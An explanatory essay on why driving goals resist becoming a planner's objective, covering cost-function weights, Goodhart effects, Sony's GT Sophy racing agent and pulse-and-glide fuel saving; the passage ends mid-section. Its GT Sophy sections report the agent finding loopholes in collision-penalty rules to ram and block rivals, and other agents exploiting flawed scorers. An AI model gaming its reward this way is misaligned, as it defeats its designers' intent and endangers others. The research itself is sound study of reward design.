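# Why the driving people want is hard to write as a planner's objective, and how proxies such as lap time and energy use diverge from it

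## What a planner optimises and what people want from a drive

The planner is the part of an automated driving system that chooses the car's trajectory, meaning its path and its speed at each moment, for the next few seconds. It uses predictions from other software, which detects nearby road users and estimates where they will go. Because the scene keeps changing, the planner chooses a new trajectory repeatedly during a drive, and each time it needs a rule for ranking the many possible ones.

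Engineers usually write a planner's objective as a formula. People judge driving by safety margins, comfort, courtesy and respect for traffic law, and there is no agreed way to turn these into numbers. Travel time, lap time and fuel use are much easier to measure. A formula built from such quantities is a proxy objective, which the planner optimises in place of what people want, so the plan that scores best may not be the drive they want.

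### How a planner picks a trajectory

A typical planner generates a set of candidate trajectories, scores them and executes the one that scores best until the next round of planning replaces it. *From Learned-Mode AV-Traffic Pairing to Planner Decisions* (Wang, 2026) describes a simple planner of this kind. For each of up to four routes through the scene, it combines seven accelerations, from firm braking at −4 m/s² to speeding up at 2 m/s², with three positions in the lane, the centre and 0.75 m to either side. It then discards every candidate that leaves the mapped road or breaks a limit on speed, acceleration, curvature or jerk, which leaves about 15 in an average scene. Jerk is the rate at which acceleration changes, in m/s³. Passengers feel it as a lurch when a driver suddenly presses or releases the brake, and engineers often use it as a stand-in for discomfort.

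The survivors go to the cost function, a formula whose value the planner makes as small as possible. Its usual form is a weighted sum:

J = w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₙcₙ, or J = Σ wᵢcᵢ for short.

Each c is an attribute, a measured quantity such as delay or distance to a cyclist. Each w is a weight, which sets how much that attribute counts relative to the others. Wang's planner has four attributes. Collision is 1 if the car's outline overlaps another road user's at any point in the plan, and 0 otherwise. Clearance is a penalty that applies when the gap to another road user drops below 4 m, and it grows with the square of the shortfall. Progress takes 1 off the cost for every 50 m travelled. Comfort adds up squared acceleration, sideways acceleration and jerk. The weights are 100, 10, 1 and 1, in that order.

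Weights work as exchange rates. In this planner a certain collision costs as much as 5 km of lost progress, which no six-second plan could ever win back, so the weight of 100 looks like a ban. But the planner averages its costs over several forecasts of the traffic. A 1 per cent chance of collision therefore costs 1, the same as 50 m of progress, and a car at 50 km/h covers about 83 m in six seconds. The clearance term would raise the price of the risky plan somewhat. It is still a price. (Wang kept the weights fixed in order to compare traffic forecasts, and does not offer them as a model of good driving.)

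The alternative to a penalty is a hard constraint, a condition the planner may not break whatever the gain elsewhere. Wang uses both for jerk, removing candidates above a limit before scoring and penalising the remaining jerk in the cost function. Many planners mix the two approaches. In *Mosaic* (2026), a framework for combining several planners, a zero on any of three safety scores makes the total zero. Trajectories that pass this test are scored by a weighted average of comfort (weight 2), progress (5) and time-to-collision (7), which is the time until two road users would hit each other if both carried on as they are. With those weights, a trajectory that scores zero for comfort still beats one with full marks if its progress score is more than 0.4 higher and the rest is equal.

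In many recent systems, a neural network scores the candidate trajectories. *Test-Time Trajectory Optimization for Autonomous Driving* (Xu, Zablocki and colleagues, 2026) describes the common approach, in which one network generates the candidates from sensor data and a learned scorer picks the best. Engineers train the scorer to reproduce the scores given by an existing measure of safety, progress and comfort, so the system still depends on a hand-made measure. Reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error, also needs a formula of this kind. The formula is called a reward function and has the opposite sign, so the system learns to maximise the sum of the scores it receives at each step.

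### The automated taxi

Russell and Norvig (2020), in the standard AI textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, use an automated taxi to show what such a formula would have to contain. They ask what performance measure, or rule for judging how well a machine has done, a designer would want for the taxi. Their list has the taxi reach the correct destination, keep down fuel use, wear, trip time or cost, traffic violations and "disturbances to other drivers", and be as safe, comfortable and profitable as possible. "Obviously, some of these goals conflict," they write, "so tradeoffs will be required." The same list appears word for word in an earlier edition, whose chapter *Intelligent Agents* still described a fully automated taxi as somewhat beyond existing technology.

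Among the things people value in a drive, safety margins, comfort, courtesy and compliance with the rules are especially awkward to measure. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner, 2024) sorts the terms in published reward functions for driving by purpose, which gives a fair picture of what designers measure instead.

For safety, the simplest choice is a fixed penalty for any collision. The penalty is the same for a low-speed scrape as for hitting a pedestrian at speed, and there is none for a near miss. To measure the safety margin, designers use the distance to other road users, the headway (the gap to the vehicle in front, often in seconds) or time-to-collision. Abouelazm and colleagues favour time-to-collision because a small value nearly always means that someone must react at once. But it leaves out some of what people mean by a margin.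 A car that overtakes a cyclist on a parallel line 0.8 m away is never on a collision course, so time-to-collision indicates no danger even if the cyclist feels unsafe.

Planners usually measure comfort by acceleration and jerk. An industry standard for passenger comfort exists, but it concerns vibration reaching the spine and depends on the passenger's age, height and time on board, which makes it impractical for a car whose passengers keep changing. Acceleration and jerk also miss some kinds of discomfort. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a driver who brakes later than the passenger would like. For a moment the passenger cannot tell whether the driver has noticed the hazard, which is unpleasant even though the car may be moving smoothly.

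The reviewed reward functions mostly reduce rule compliance to staying in the lane and keeping to the speed limit. None of them strictly enforces the limit. They penalise speeding according to how far the car exceeds it, so speeding can still increase the total reward if the gain in progress is large enough.

The review has no category for courtesy. The nearest terms are rewards for respecting right of way and penalties for following too closely, which designers classify under traffic rules, comfort or safety. A planner could in principle count the braking and delay it causes others. But that requires comparing what the others did with what they would have done had the car behaved differently, and a recording of real traffic shows only what they did.

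### Why the list resists becoming a formula

Knox and colleagues, most of whom worked for the car supplier Bosch, give several reasons why it is so hard to turn the list into a formula. The most basic is the number of attributes. Besides the items on the taxi list, they count pollution and the effects on people in other cars, pedestrians, cyclists and whoever maintains the road. A designer has to think of every attribute, find a way to measure each one and combine the results into a single number. Even an attribute that sounds easy to measure can be measured badly. If progress means the fraction of the route completed, a taxi that always stops halfway scores the same on average as one that completes half its trips and cancels the other half before setting off. Knox and colleagues would much rather use the second service, as would most passengers.

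The attributes also have no common unit. Delay is measured in seconds, clearance in metres and discomfort in m/s³. Breaking the law can lead to a fine, some hours with the police or a prison sentence, and there is no obvious rate for converting one into another. Wang's comfort term removes the units by dividing acceleration by 4 m/s² and jerk by 6 m/s³. As a result, braking at 4 m/s² for the whole plan carries the same penalty as losing 50 m of progress, before any penalty for jerk. That rate may be about right, but it can't be derived from physics, and a passenger with a hot coffee would choose a different one from a passenger who is late for a train.

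Knox and colleagues suggest money as the common unit, which they found less far-fetched than they had expected. Government agencies already put a value on small reductions in the risk of death. The US Department of Transportation's figure for 2020 was $11.6 million per statistical life. A full financial objective would need comparable figures for a cyclist's fright, or for the annoyance of a driver who has to brake because the automated car pulled out.

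Deciding whose annoyance counts, and how much, is also difficult. The people with a stake in a drive include passengers, taxi firms, manufacturers, regulators, pedestrians and residents along the road, and the weight of their interests varies by place and vehicle. Russell and Norvig point out that a taxi driver usually does not know whether a new passenger prefers a cautious or an aggressive style. The right objective may therefore change from street to street and passenger to passenger. In their review, Abouelazm and colleagues found no reward function that adapted to context in this way.

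There is no accepted test of whether an objective is right. Knox and colleagues looked for research on how to measure the fit between a formula and the interests of the people it affects, and found none. They report that designers tend to train a system, watch it drive and adjust the formula if they dislike what they see. To improve on this, Knox and colleagues proposed a set of manual checks. Three years later, Abouelazm and colleagues found no other framework for validating a reward function, and they considered some of the checks impractical to carry out by hand in a domain as complex as driving.

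### A cyclist and a fixed weight

An example shows how these difficulties end up in a single number. A car is behind a cyclist on a narrow road. Its cost function adds 1 for every second of delay, plus w for every metre by which the passing gap falls short of 1.5 m. If the car waits 8 seconds, it reaches a wider stretch where it can pass with plenty of room, and the cost is 8. If it passes now, the gap is 0.8 m, which is 0.7 m short, so the cost is 0.7w.

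The car passes close whenever 0.7w is less than 8, that is, whenever w is below about 11.4. Suppose the designer dislikes the close pass and raises w to 12. The penalty for passing close is now 8.4 and the penalty for waiting is 8, so the car waits. On another road the wait is 20 seconds, which raises the penalty for waiting to 20, so the car passes at 0.8 m. The same weight protects the cyclist only when the wait is short, although the cyclist needs just as much room in both scenes.

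Raising the weight further only increases the longest wait the car will accept. The car passes close once the wait is longer than 0.7w seconds, so w has to exceed 28.6 to make it wait 20 seconds and 85.7 to make it wait a full minute. For any finite weight, a long enough narrow stretch of road will still make the car pass close. A large weight also distorts the car's behaviour in other scenes. With w at 86, the penalty for passing at 1.4 m is 8.6, so the car will wait 8 seconds to avoid a gap that is 10 cm short of the ideal.

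A hard constraint of 1.5 m clearance removes the trade-off. The car never passes close, but it stays behind the cyclist for as long as the road stays narrow, with a queue building up behind it. It rejects a gap of 1.45 m just as it rejects one of 0.8 m. Many people would accept this for a cyclist but be less happy with it for something like a parked van that sticks out slightly into the lane.

The weights could also change with the scene. In *Language-Driven Cost Optimization for Autonomous Driving* (2026), a language model receives a description of the scene, the current weights and any request from the user, and returns new weights as whole numbers from 0 to 10. A system like this could raise w whenever a cyclist is ahead, although its prompt has a slot only for the user's wishes, not the cyclist's. The language model would then set how much the cyclist's room is worth, and there is still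 no accepted test of whether it does this well.

### Why stronger optimisation widens the gap

A flawed formula does limited harm as long as the planner chooses among a few ordinary trajectories, because in ordinary driving the proxy mostly matches the aim. Plans with little jerk tend to be comfortable, and plans with a large gap tend to feel safe. The harder a planner searches, the more unusual trajectories it finds, including more that score well because of the formula's flaws. This is a case of Goodhart's law, which Knox and colleagues quote in its familiar form: when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure.

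Goodhart's law applies more strongly in some cases than in others. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) summarises mathematical work in which the effect of optimising a proxy depends on the tails of two distributions, roughly how often extreme values occur in the goal and in the error between proxy and goal. If extreme values are more common in the goal, pushing the proxy higher keeps helping. As extreme errors become more common, further optimisation first becomes useless and then harmful, because the top-scoring options are increasingly the ones with the biggest errors.

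Xu and colleagues saw both outcomes with driving planners. Their method, TOAD, samples trajectories around the planner's first choice, keeps the best-scoring eighth and repeats the sampling around those. They measured the results with a benchmark score out of 100 that covers collisions, lane-keeping, progress and comfort. The strongest planner they started from scored 54.6. Searching with its own scorer raised this to 56.3. Searching with two other scorers, which had learned only from a fixed list of trajectories, lowered it to 24.7 and 40.1.

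Only one of those two drops is clear evidence against hard search. The scorer that ended at 24.7 had already lowered the result to 38.2 when it only re-ranked the planner's existing candidates, and the search then made the result much worse. The other scorer gave 39.0 at re-ranking and stayed about level, so it was poor for this planner from the start. Even with the good scorer, the benchmark result on a different planner peaked after five rounds of search and then declined. Xu and colleagues recovered most of the loss by stopping the search when the scorer's confidence fell and by checking its choices against the planner's own scorer, which brought the two bad results back to 54.2 and 54.8. *CLOVER* (2026), another planner with a learned scorer, avoids unrestricted maximisation for the same reason.

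The benchmark stands in for the true aim in these experiments, but it is also a proxy. *When the Score Becomes the Target* (2026) found that optimising a driving score need not improve the motion the planner requests.

An ordinary accuracy check may not reveal any of this. In *Goodhart in the Planner*, Bakshi and Bose (2026) had simulated robots, rather than cars, search for actions that scored well on a reward learned from human preferences. More intensive search cut true performance by up to 76 per cent, while the learned reward still agreed with 75 to 97 per cent of the human judgements held back for testing. In a drawer-opening task, the simple imitation policy from which the search began succeeded in 10 out of 10 runs, but after the search the robot succeeded in none out of 20.

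### What happens to the things left out

A formula can also leave out an attribute, which in effect gives it a weight of zero. The planner will then give up any amount of that attribute for the smallest gain in something else. Knox and colleagues note that an objective that rewards progress and contains nothing about the passenger may result in high acceleration and jerk. Such omissions are common. Abouelazm and colleagues list nine publications that left comfort out of the reward function, and found that the functions they reviewed consistently omitted fuel and other running costs.

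In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) showed when omitting something from an objective is bound to end badly. In their model, a person cares about several attributes of the world and always prefers more of each. Resources are limited, so beyond some point more of one attribute means less of another. The person gives a robot an objective that includes only some of the attributes, and the robot keeps raising its score on that objective for as long as it can.

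They first show that if the process settles, every attribute missing from the objective ends up at its lowest possible value. If a missing attribute were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it a little further, use the freed resources to raise an attribute that does count, and score higher, so the process would not have settled.

That need not be a disaster, since the minimum might be tolerable. The main theorem gives two conditions that together make it a disaster. First, moving the world too far in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or bad for the person, which is typically the case when each further gain is worth less, or takes more to achieve, than the one before. Second, at least one of the unmentioned attributes must be able to fall far enough. If both conditions hold, the person eventually ends up worse off than at the start, whichever attributes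 the objective mentions and however the robot optimises it. The loss will exceed any given amount if the minimum is low enough.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a system that recommends online content, and the same arithmetic works for a drive. Suppose a drive has four attributes, which are time saved, fuel saved, comfort and room for others. Its value is their total, and their squares can add up to at most 100. The car starts out gentle and slow, with 1 for time, 1 for fuel and 7 each for comfort and room, a total of 16. The planner's objective includes only time and fuel. At first the total rises, reaching 20 when all four attributes are at 5, and an engineer who stopped watching there would conclude that the objective was a good one. But the planner continues until time and fuel are at about 7.1 each and comfort and room are at zero. The total is then 14.1, lower than at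 the start, although the planner's own score has risen from 2 to 14.1.

A real planner optimises only a few seconds ahead, under hard constraints that cap acceleration and jerk. In the theorem's terms, a hard constraint raises the minimum value an attribute can take, which keeps the loss bounded. The first result still applies, because a planner with a cap on jerk and nothing else to make it drive smoothly can be expected to drive close to the cap whenever that saves time. The cap therefore has to be set at a level passengers find acceptable, which is stricter than what is physically safe.

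The same paper describes two remedies. In the first, the robot leaves every unmentioned attribute unchanged, so any gain on the proxy is a real gain. This requires a list of what not to disturb, which is much the same list the designer failed to write down. In the second, the person revises the objective at regular intervals, each time naming the attributes that matter most at that point. This guarantees improvement as long as the robot wastes nothing and changes the world slowly compared with the time the person needs to react. Engineers do something similar when they adjust a cost function between software releases, but there is no time to do this during an overtaking manoeuvre, so the car has to use the weights it already has.

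## Lap time: Sony's racing agent and the rules of fair racing

Racing has a clearer aim than almost any other kind of driving. A driver alone on a circuit wants the shortest lap time, which a clock measures directly. With other cars on the track, the aim is to finish ahead of them within rules of sportsmanship that officials interpret case by case. Sony's AI research division used reinforcement learning to train GT Sophy, a neural network, to pursue both aims in the PlayStation game Gran Turismo Sport. *Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning* (Wurman, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) describes its training and its results against some of the world's best players.

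Ten times a second, GT Sophy receives the state of the car, the shape of roughly the next six seconds of track, and the positions and speeds of nearby rivals, and outputs a steering command and a throttle or brake command. It does not list candidate trajectories and score them. The scoring happened earlier, in training, when an algorithm adjusted the network over thousands of hours of driving so that it collected as much reward as possible.

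### Alone on the track

In July 2021 three leading players each tried to beat GT Sophy's lap time on a different circuit. All three failed, even though they could watch a "ghost" of its car as they drove.

| Driver | Circuit | Driver's best lap (s) | GT Sophy's lap (s) | Difference (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emily Jones | Dragon Trail Seaside | 107.964 | 106.417 | 1.547 |
| Valerio Gallo | Lago Maggiore | 114.466 | 114.249 | 0.217 |
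| Igor Fraga | Circuit de la Sarthe | 194.888 | 193.080 | 1.808 |

The players liked GT Sophy's driving. Fraga said that it carried more speed into corners on a line that drivers had never realised was possible. Jones noticed that she was braking later than GT Sophy for the first corner and losing out on the exit. After seeing GT Sophy's line, Gallo cut his own best time to 114.181 seconds. Optimising lap time had produced driving that experts wanted to copy, as one would hope when the measure is nearly the same as the aim.

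Even so, Wurman and colleagues did not train GT Sophy on lap time itself. The direct way to do so is a fixed penalty of 1 at every time step, so the total over a lap is the lap time in tenths of a second. They tried this at Lago Maggiore and got laps of more than 130 seconds. In their first draft, which a referee quotes in the *Peer Review File* published with the paper, they reported that the car did not learn to complete the track.

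They instead rewarded the car's progress along the track. The reward at each step is l′ − l, where l and l′ are the car's distances in metres along the track's centre line before and after the step. Over a training run of fixed duration, these rewards add up to the distance covered, so a faster car gets a higher total. Five networks trained separately with this reward had an average lap time of 114.47 seconds.

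The difference probably comes from the timing of the feedback. A beginner that keeps hitting the barriers gets a penalty of 1 per step whatever it does, and can reduce the total only by finishing a lap, which it can't yet do. The progress reward gives it credit for every metre. Discounting further weakens the incentive to finish a lap under the fixed penalty. GT Sophy's training valued a reward about 1 per cent less for each step of delay, so the end of a lap, more than 1,100 steps away, counted for less than a hundred-thousandth of its full value. Wurman and colleagues call the progress reward and the penalties used with it shaping rewards, because they give the learner quick feedback as it works towards the real goal. Training on a proxy can therefore work better than training on the true aim, even when the true aim is easy to measure.

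This proxy was also flawed, because a car that cuts across the inside of a corner jumps ahead along the centre line and earns a large reward. The designers therefore gave no reward for progress made off the course. They also added a penalty equal to the time spent off course multiplied by the square of the speed. When they removed that penalty, the average lap at Lago Maggiore slowed to 115.07 seconds and the share of laps within the track limits fell from 98 to 90 per cent.

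The Circuit de la Sarthe needed its own version of the penalty. Cars go so fast there that squaring their speed produced enormous numbers, so the team used plain speed instead. The corners are also particularly easy to cut, so the team doubled the penalty at the first and last chicanes, which are tight S-shaped bends. They tuned all the weights by hand for each circuit.

### Why progress alone taught the car to follow

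When rivals are on the track, progress no longer matches the aim. GT Sophy learned to stay behind the car ahead if that car was fast enough.

A made-up example shows why. Suppose both cars are doing 200 km/h, a successful pass would let GT Sophy go 2 km/h faster, and one attempt in ten ends in a spin that leaves the car standing for three seconds. With GT Sophy's discounting, the extra progress from passing is worth only about 5 metres, while the expected loss from a spin is about 14 metres. Following is therefore the better choice under this discounting, even though it can never win the race.

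Wurman and colleagues added a passing reward. For each rival between 20 metres behind and 40 metres ahead, GT Sophy earned reward for every metre it gained and lost the same amount for every metre it gave up. Without the loss, a car could drop back and overtake the same rival over and over, collecting the reward each time.

The passing reward is itself a proxy for finishing position, and it led to some poor tactics. J. Christian Gerdes, who researches full-size automated race cars and refereed the paper, examined the July 2021 race at Seaside, where three GT Sophy cars ran close together and fell behind the rest of the field. He wrote that an experienced driver would often follow for a while, because attacking and defending slow both cars. He blamed the passing reward for using too short a time horizon.

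An improved GT Sophy still had the habit that October. It took the first chance to pass on a straight, sometimes leaving the rival enough road to pass it back. It also attacked cars that were about to slow down anyway to serve a penalty.

### Contact, blame and the stewards

In Gran Turismo competitions, human stewards review incidents and hand out penalties, which the game enforces by slowing the offender to 100 km/h in certain zones of the track. The rules do not forbid contact, and some accidental bumping is normal. The stewards decide whether a bump deserves a penalty by looking at who caused it and what happened to the cars afterwards.

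GT Sophy was trained with much less information. The game reported that two cars had touched, but not whose fault it was, and the reward for each tenth of a second depended only on the situation just before and just after. Suppose a driver brakes for a difficult corner a fraction of a second earlier than expected, and the car behind runs into him. The stewards will penalise the car behind, even though the front driver's misjudgement set off the accident. A tap that is harmless on a straight can make a car spin at the entrance to a corner, and the damage may appear only seconds later. To judge blame, a steward has to consider what each driver could reasonably have expected and what would have happened otherwise, and positions and speeds do not contain that information.

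One referee thought the paper's discussion of etiquette amounted to a ban on certain collisions and suggested cutting it. Wurman and colleagues replied that etiquette was one of the hardest things to quantify and that the criteria for "unsportsmanlike" remained subjective.

Sony AI's *Don't Cross That Line! How Our AI Agent Learned Sportsmanship* (2022) describes how the team tried to write the penalty. GT Sophy was penalized for any contact, whoever caused it, in its first tests against skilled drivers at Polyphony Digital, the game's developer. It sometimes braked around opponents for no good reason and gave way when they approached. Keeping its distance was the surest way to avoid the penalty, but an opponent who noticed could have bullied it off the road.

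To show the effect more clearly, the team trained a version of the agent with very large collision penalties. It pulled over, waited for the other cars to pass and then drove round the track alone.

The team next tried to penalise only the collisions that GT Sophy caused. They considered training a classifier, a program that would learn from labelled examples which driver was to blame, but they had too few labelled collisions. Instead, they wrote rules by hand, based on the examples they had and on conversations with stewards. Every set of rules they tried had loopholes that let GT Sophy hit a rival without being penalised, and it found them in training.

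Just over a week before the July 2021 event, Polyphony's test drivers raced against the latest version of the agent. It crashed into opponents to push them aside and blocked aggressively when they tried to pass. The drivers warned that officials would disqualify it from the event for poor sportsmanship.

In the week that remained, the team went back to penalising any contact, but kept that penalty small and added heavier ones for clear offences. The final reward function adds up three terms:

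- The any-collision penalty is a fixed amount for contact with another car, regardless of fault.
- The rear-end penalty applies when GT Sophy hits a car in front. It grows with the square of the difference in speed, so a bump at 20 km/h costs four times as much as one at 10 km/h.
- The unsporting-collision penalty, which the team used only at Sarthe, is a further fixed amount for rear-ending a car, sideswiping one on a straight or colliding in a bend, unless the other car ran into GT Sophy from behind.

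The first term removed the loopholes by penalizing every contact. The other two penalized bad driving without deterring the agent from racing close to another car. At Sarthe the team had also tried simply raising the any-collision penalty, but the agent again drove very timidly.

*A Champion-level Vision-based Reinforcement Learning Agent for Competitive Racing in Gran Turismo* (Lee, Seno and colleagues, 2025) describes a later Sony agent whose reward has a weight of 1 for progress, 3 for ground gained on a rival and 6 for the penalty on any contact, with a further penalty that depends on speed. If distances are in metres, as in the original formula, gaining two metres on a rival offsets the penalty for a moment of gentle contact.

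The human team won in July by 86 points to 70. The GT Sophy cars received two collision infractions and one warning, and the humans received one infraction. Sony's team had made the driving acceptable in a week but had overcorrected somewhat, and Wurman and colleagues later described the July version as timid around other cars. At one point on Sarthe, it slowed down and moved over to let a rival through.

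For the rematch in October, Sony's researchers used a larger network, better training and small changes to the reward. The four GT Sophy cars beat the human team by 104 points to 52. But they still received two penalties for excessive contact in the race at Sarthe, where the humans received one penalty and two warnings.

Wurman and colleagues also tested the effect of the collision penalties. They trained versions of the agent without some or all of them, raced each against the October version and counted "questionable collisions", a rough estimate of the contacts that might draw a penalty. The agent drove notably more aggressively as they removed penalties, and test drivers and stewards judged all of these versions much too unsportsmanlike.

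### The same reward with different opponents

Early in the project, a penalty for any contact made GT Sophy drive timidly, yet the version that won in October had a similar penalty. Sony AI attributes the difference partly to skill. One early method of sensing rivals measured the distance to them along virtual rays but did not directly give their speed. The final method supplied the position, velocity and acceleration of each nearby car. With better information, a larger network and more practice in traffic, GT Sophy could drive close to others without touching them, so it had less to gain from keeping away.

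How courteously an agent drives depends on its practice opponents as well as its reward function. The team trained five agents against each of three groups of opponents. Agents trained only against the game's built-in drivers scored moderately and caused many collisions when they raced the October GT Sophy, because they had never learned to deal with other styles of driving. Those trained against accident-prone cars kept away from everyone and were not competitive, apparently because they had learned that being near another car usually led to a crash. Those trained against a mixture of built-in drivers and well-behaved trained agents did best on both points and collisions.

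Even with a good reward and good opponents, training kept producing agents that differed slightly from one another, so the team chose among them by hand. They filtered thousands of saved versions by lap time, collisions and time off course, tested the remaining ones in set situations and ran tournaments between the best. A committee studied rankings and videos, and test drivers gave their impressions. The committee picked a separate version to drive the first 2,100 metres at Sarthe, where the start was crowded.

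When a referee objected to the amount of human guidance, Wurman and colleagues answered that the guidance was necessary because nobody had specified sportsmanship precisely. They had adjusted the reward by trial and error, as most designers do, and left the last part of the judgement to people.

### Language models as reward designers

Later work uses AI models for part of this labour. In *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) started from a one-line instruction to "win races while obeying standard motorsport racing rules and maintaining good sportsmanship". A language model, GPT-4o, turned this into ten reward functions written in code. The system kept five of them and trained an agent on each for a fifth of the usual time. A second model, GPT-4.1, compared the agents in pairs, using video and driving data from the start of a race. A person watched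 the winner and wrote comments, which GPT-4o used to write the next ten functions. After four rounds, the system trained a final agent in full.

To choose five functions out of ten without training them all, Ma and colleagues used the trajectory alignment coefficient. It measures how often a reward function ranks pairs of recorded drives in the same order as a judge:

σ = (2P − n) / n

n is the number of pairs and P the number on which they agree. Agreement on 8 pairs out of 10 gives 0.6, full agreement gives 1 and random guessing gives about 0. In principle, this lets designers check a formula against human taste with little effort, which they badly need. But the coefficient needed about 100 comparisons to be a useful guide to which agent would turn out better, and each run collected at most 40. Ma and colleagues concluded that the filter had probably contributed little.

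They repeated the whole process ten times and tested the final agents in four-lap races from last place against 19 built-in drivers. All ten met the standard for clean driving, and three finished higher on average than GT Sophy. The best averaged 243 metres from the leading car, compared with 318 for GT Sophy and 549 for a human expert. When a language model wrote the comments in place of the person, only three runs in ten met the standard.

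The standard measured how long an agent spent touching other cars and how long it spent off the course. An agent passed if neither time was longer than the longest for that measure among five GT Sophy agents. Lee and colleagues had used contact time in a similar way, with a human champion's longest time as the limit.

Contact time is easy to measure, but it leaves out most of what stewards look at, including who was to blame. A brief tap that sends a rival into the wall adds less to the total than a long, harmless rub along a straight. Aggressive blocking that forces the other driver to brake adds nothing, although it was one of the two faults that nearly kept GT Sophy out of the July event. The results show that a language model can write a reward function for fast driving with little contact, but they are weak evidence of sportsmanship.

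Ma and colleagues asked ten people who knew the game to judge, from video alone, which of two agents had better followed the instruction. They agreed with one another on 79 per cent of the pairs. GPT-4.1's choices matched theirs on 74 per cent when it had driving data as well as video, but on only 63 per cent with video alone. Since people who know the game disagree on about one pair in five, no formula could match all of them.

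The experiments also showed that similar scores do not guarantee similar driving. Ma and colleagues took a reward function that had given poor results and adjusted its weights until its scores correlated almost perfectly with those of a good one. In one test, the retrained agent finished higher than before but also collided more.

Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, use the coefficient to find the weights directly. First they gave eleven reinforcement learning practitioners a simpler task, a game called Lunar Lander whose reward function has eight weights. The practitioners changed the weights more than 40 times on average before they were satisfied. Rewards from those who could see the coefficient taught the lander to hit its target 63 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent without it.

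The researchers then had a program learn reward weights for Gran Turismo 7 from pairs of drives, ranked from aggressive to timid by measures such as collisions and time off the track. The standard reward gives overtaking and collisions a weight of 0.5 each. For the aggressive style, the program raised overtaking to 2.7 and cut collisions to almost zero. For the timid style, it set overtaking to zero and collisions to 2.4.

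The timid agents finished significantly lower than agents with the standard reward. The aggressive ones collided more and left the track more often, but didn't finish significantly higher, since heavy contact can spin the attacker too. Some restraint is therefore in a driver's own interest. The harder part of sportsmanship is restraint that loses a driver places, and we can't tell from these weights how much of it stewards would expect.

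### Sportsmanship as explicit rules

Other researchers write specific racing rules into the planner. *Fair Play in the Fast Lane* (Huang, Hao and colleagues, 2025) formalises two that protect an attacking car from the defender in front. The defender counts as blocking when it is ahead and the two cars overlap sideways. Under the one-motion rule, the defender may move across to block only once, so the sequence clear, blocked, clear, blocked is a violation. Under the enough-space rule, the defender may not move across on an attacker that is passing along the edge of the track and is more than 1.5 m/s faster.

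The upper level of their planner searches sequences of sideways moves by both cars, and the lower level computes the resulting trajectories. Each car's score rises with its own progress and falls with its rival's, and a defender that breaks a rule loses 15 points. In simulations of the one-motion rule on a straight, repeated blocking gained the defender roughly 6 metres, so the 15-point penalty effectively banned it. A defender that planned with the penalty never broke the rule.

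Whether the one-motion rule helped the attacker depended on whether the attacker expected the defender to follow it. When both cars planned with the rule, the attacker finished 4.3 metres ahead on average. When only the defender did, the attacker finished 2.1 metres behind, the same result as with no rule, because it expected the defender to block again and never tried the second move that would have got it past. When only the attacker planned with the rule, the defender's violation rate was 94 per cent. A rule of fair play therefore depends on both cars planning with it, so a penalty in one car's objective is not enough.

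These rules are much easier to apply than a steward's judgement because they use thresholds instead. *Regulation-Aware Game-Theoretic Motion Planning for Autonomous Racing* (2025) also uses thresholds to define right of way. The attacker gains it by getting within a set distance of the defender with enough room to the side, and the defender must then leave space if possible. Someone has to choose the distances, which determine how strict the rule is. In the drone races of *Strategizing at Speed* (2026), an automated referee makes every ruling based on positions and velocities, which is possible because the designers wrote the rules for it.

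Huang and colleagues tested two cars at up to 12 m/s, about 43 km/h. Their search works poorly with more cars or longer sequences of moves. The method can enforce a rule that someone has already made precise, but the stewards in GT Sophy's races mostly penalised contact, and the rules on contact are vague.

### From the circuit to the road

Gerdes praised the work on GT Sophy but objected to the first draft's claim that it had produced a champion race car driver. He wrote that it had produced a champion at a racing game, and that controlling a real car was a big step from there. The game's physics are somewhat forgiving, and tyre wear was switched off for the races. The training took tens of thousands of hours of driving, more than any real race car has ever done.

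Racing and road driving also have different aims. Everyone accepts finishing order as the measure of success in a race, so the team could concentrate on one difficult addition, fairness to other drivers. GT Sophy's reward did not include fuel or passenger comfort. Racing drivers have agreed to compete and accept some contact, and stewards review what happens. A steward's tolerance for small bumps is no guide to what road users will accept, because cyclists and pedestrians have made no such agreement and nobody reviews each encounter on a public road.

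The problem with the collision penalty carries over better to road cars. Their sensors can also detect contact and distance but not blame, and heavily penalizing the car whenever it gets close to other road users would make it wait too long, as with the cyclist on the narrow road. The mistake would be harder to spot on a road, because a car that parked at the roadside could have a perfect collision record, while the GT Sophy that parked at the trackside had obviously lost the race.

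Sony's team could let GT Sophy ram expert drivers in a test, listen to the complaints and retrain it within a week, because the crashes hurt nobody. Designers of road planners can use this kind of trial and error only in simulation, where someone also has to model the other road users. A planner trained with a poor model of them may cause collisions on real roads. In the game, the agents that had practised only against the built-in drivers caused many of their collisions when they met cars that drove differently.

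## Energy use: the speed pattern that saves fuel and disturbs passengers

Fuel use is as easy to measure as lap time, and far more people want to save fuel. For a car with a combustion engine, the speed pattern that burns the least fuel on an open road is often uneven, though most of these people would probably expect an economical car to drive smoothly. The car accelerates with the engine at its most efficient power, coasts until it has lost some speed, and then accelerates again. Engineers call this pulse-and-glide. It is one technique of eco-driving, which means driving in a way that uses less energy.

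### Why an uneven speed saves fuel

A petrol engine gets more work out of each gram of fuel at fairly high power than at low power. Cruising at a steady speed takes little power, so the engine runs inefficiently for the whole trip. With pulse-and-glide, the engine runs efficiently while the car accelerates, and then the car coasts without engine power.

Whitehair, Denlinger and Fathy (2020), in *Pulse-and-Glide Driving with Drivability Constraints*, modelled this for a 1991 Dodge Caravan. In their model, the fuel burned for each joule of work is

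β(P) = β₀ + (γ/2)(P − P₀)²

where P is the engine's power in watts, P₀ is 30,000 W, β₀ is 6.5 × 10⁻⁵ and γ is 1.1 × 10⁻¹³. They print no units for β, but grams per joule makes sense, because β₀ then works out at 234 grams per kilowatt-hour, a typical figure for a petrol engine at its best. Multiplying β by P gives the fuel burned per second.

Suppose the van needs 10 kW on average, which in this model is enough for about 90 km/h. At a steady 10 kW, β is 8.7 × 10⁻⁵ and the engine burns 0.87 g/s. At 30 kW, β falls to 6.5 × 10⁻⁵. The engine then burns 1.95 g/s but only has to run for a third of the time, so it averages 0.65 g/s, which is 25 per cent less than at a steady 10 kW.

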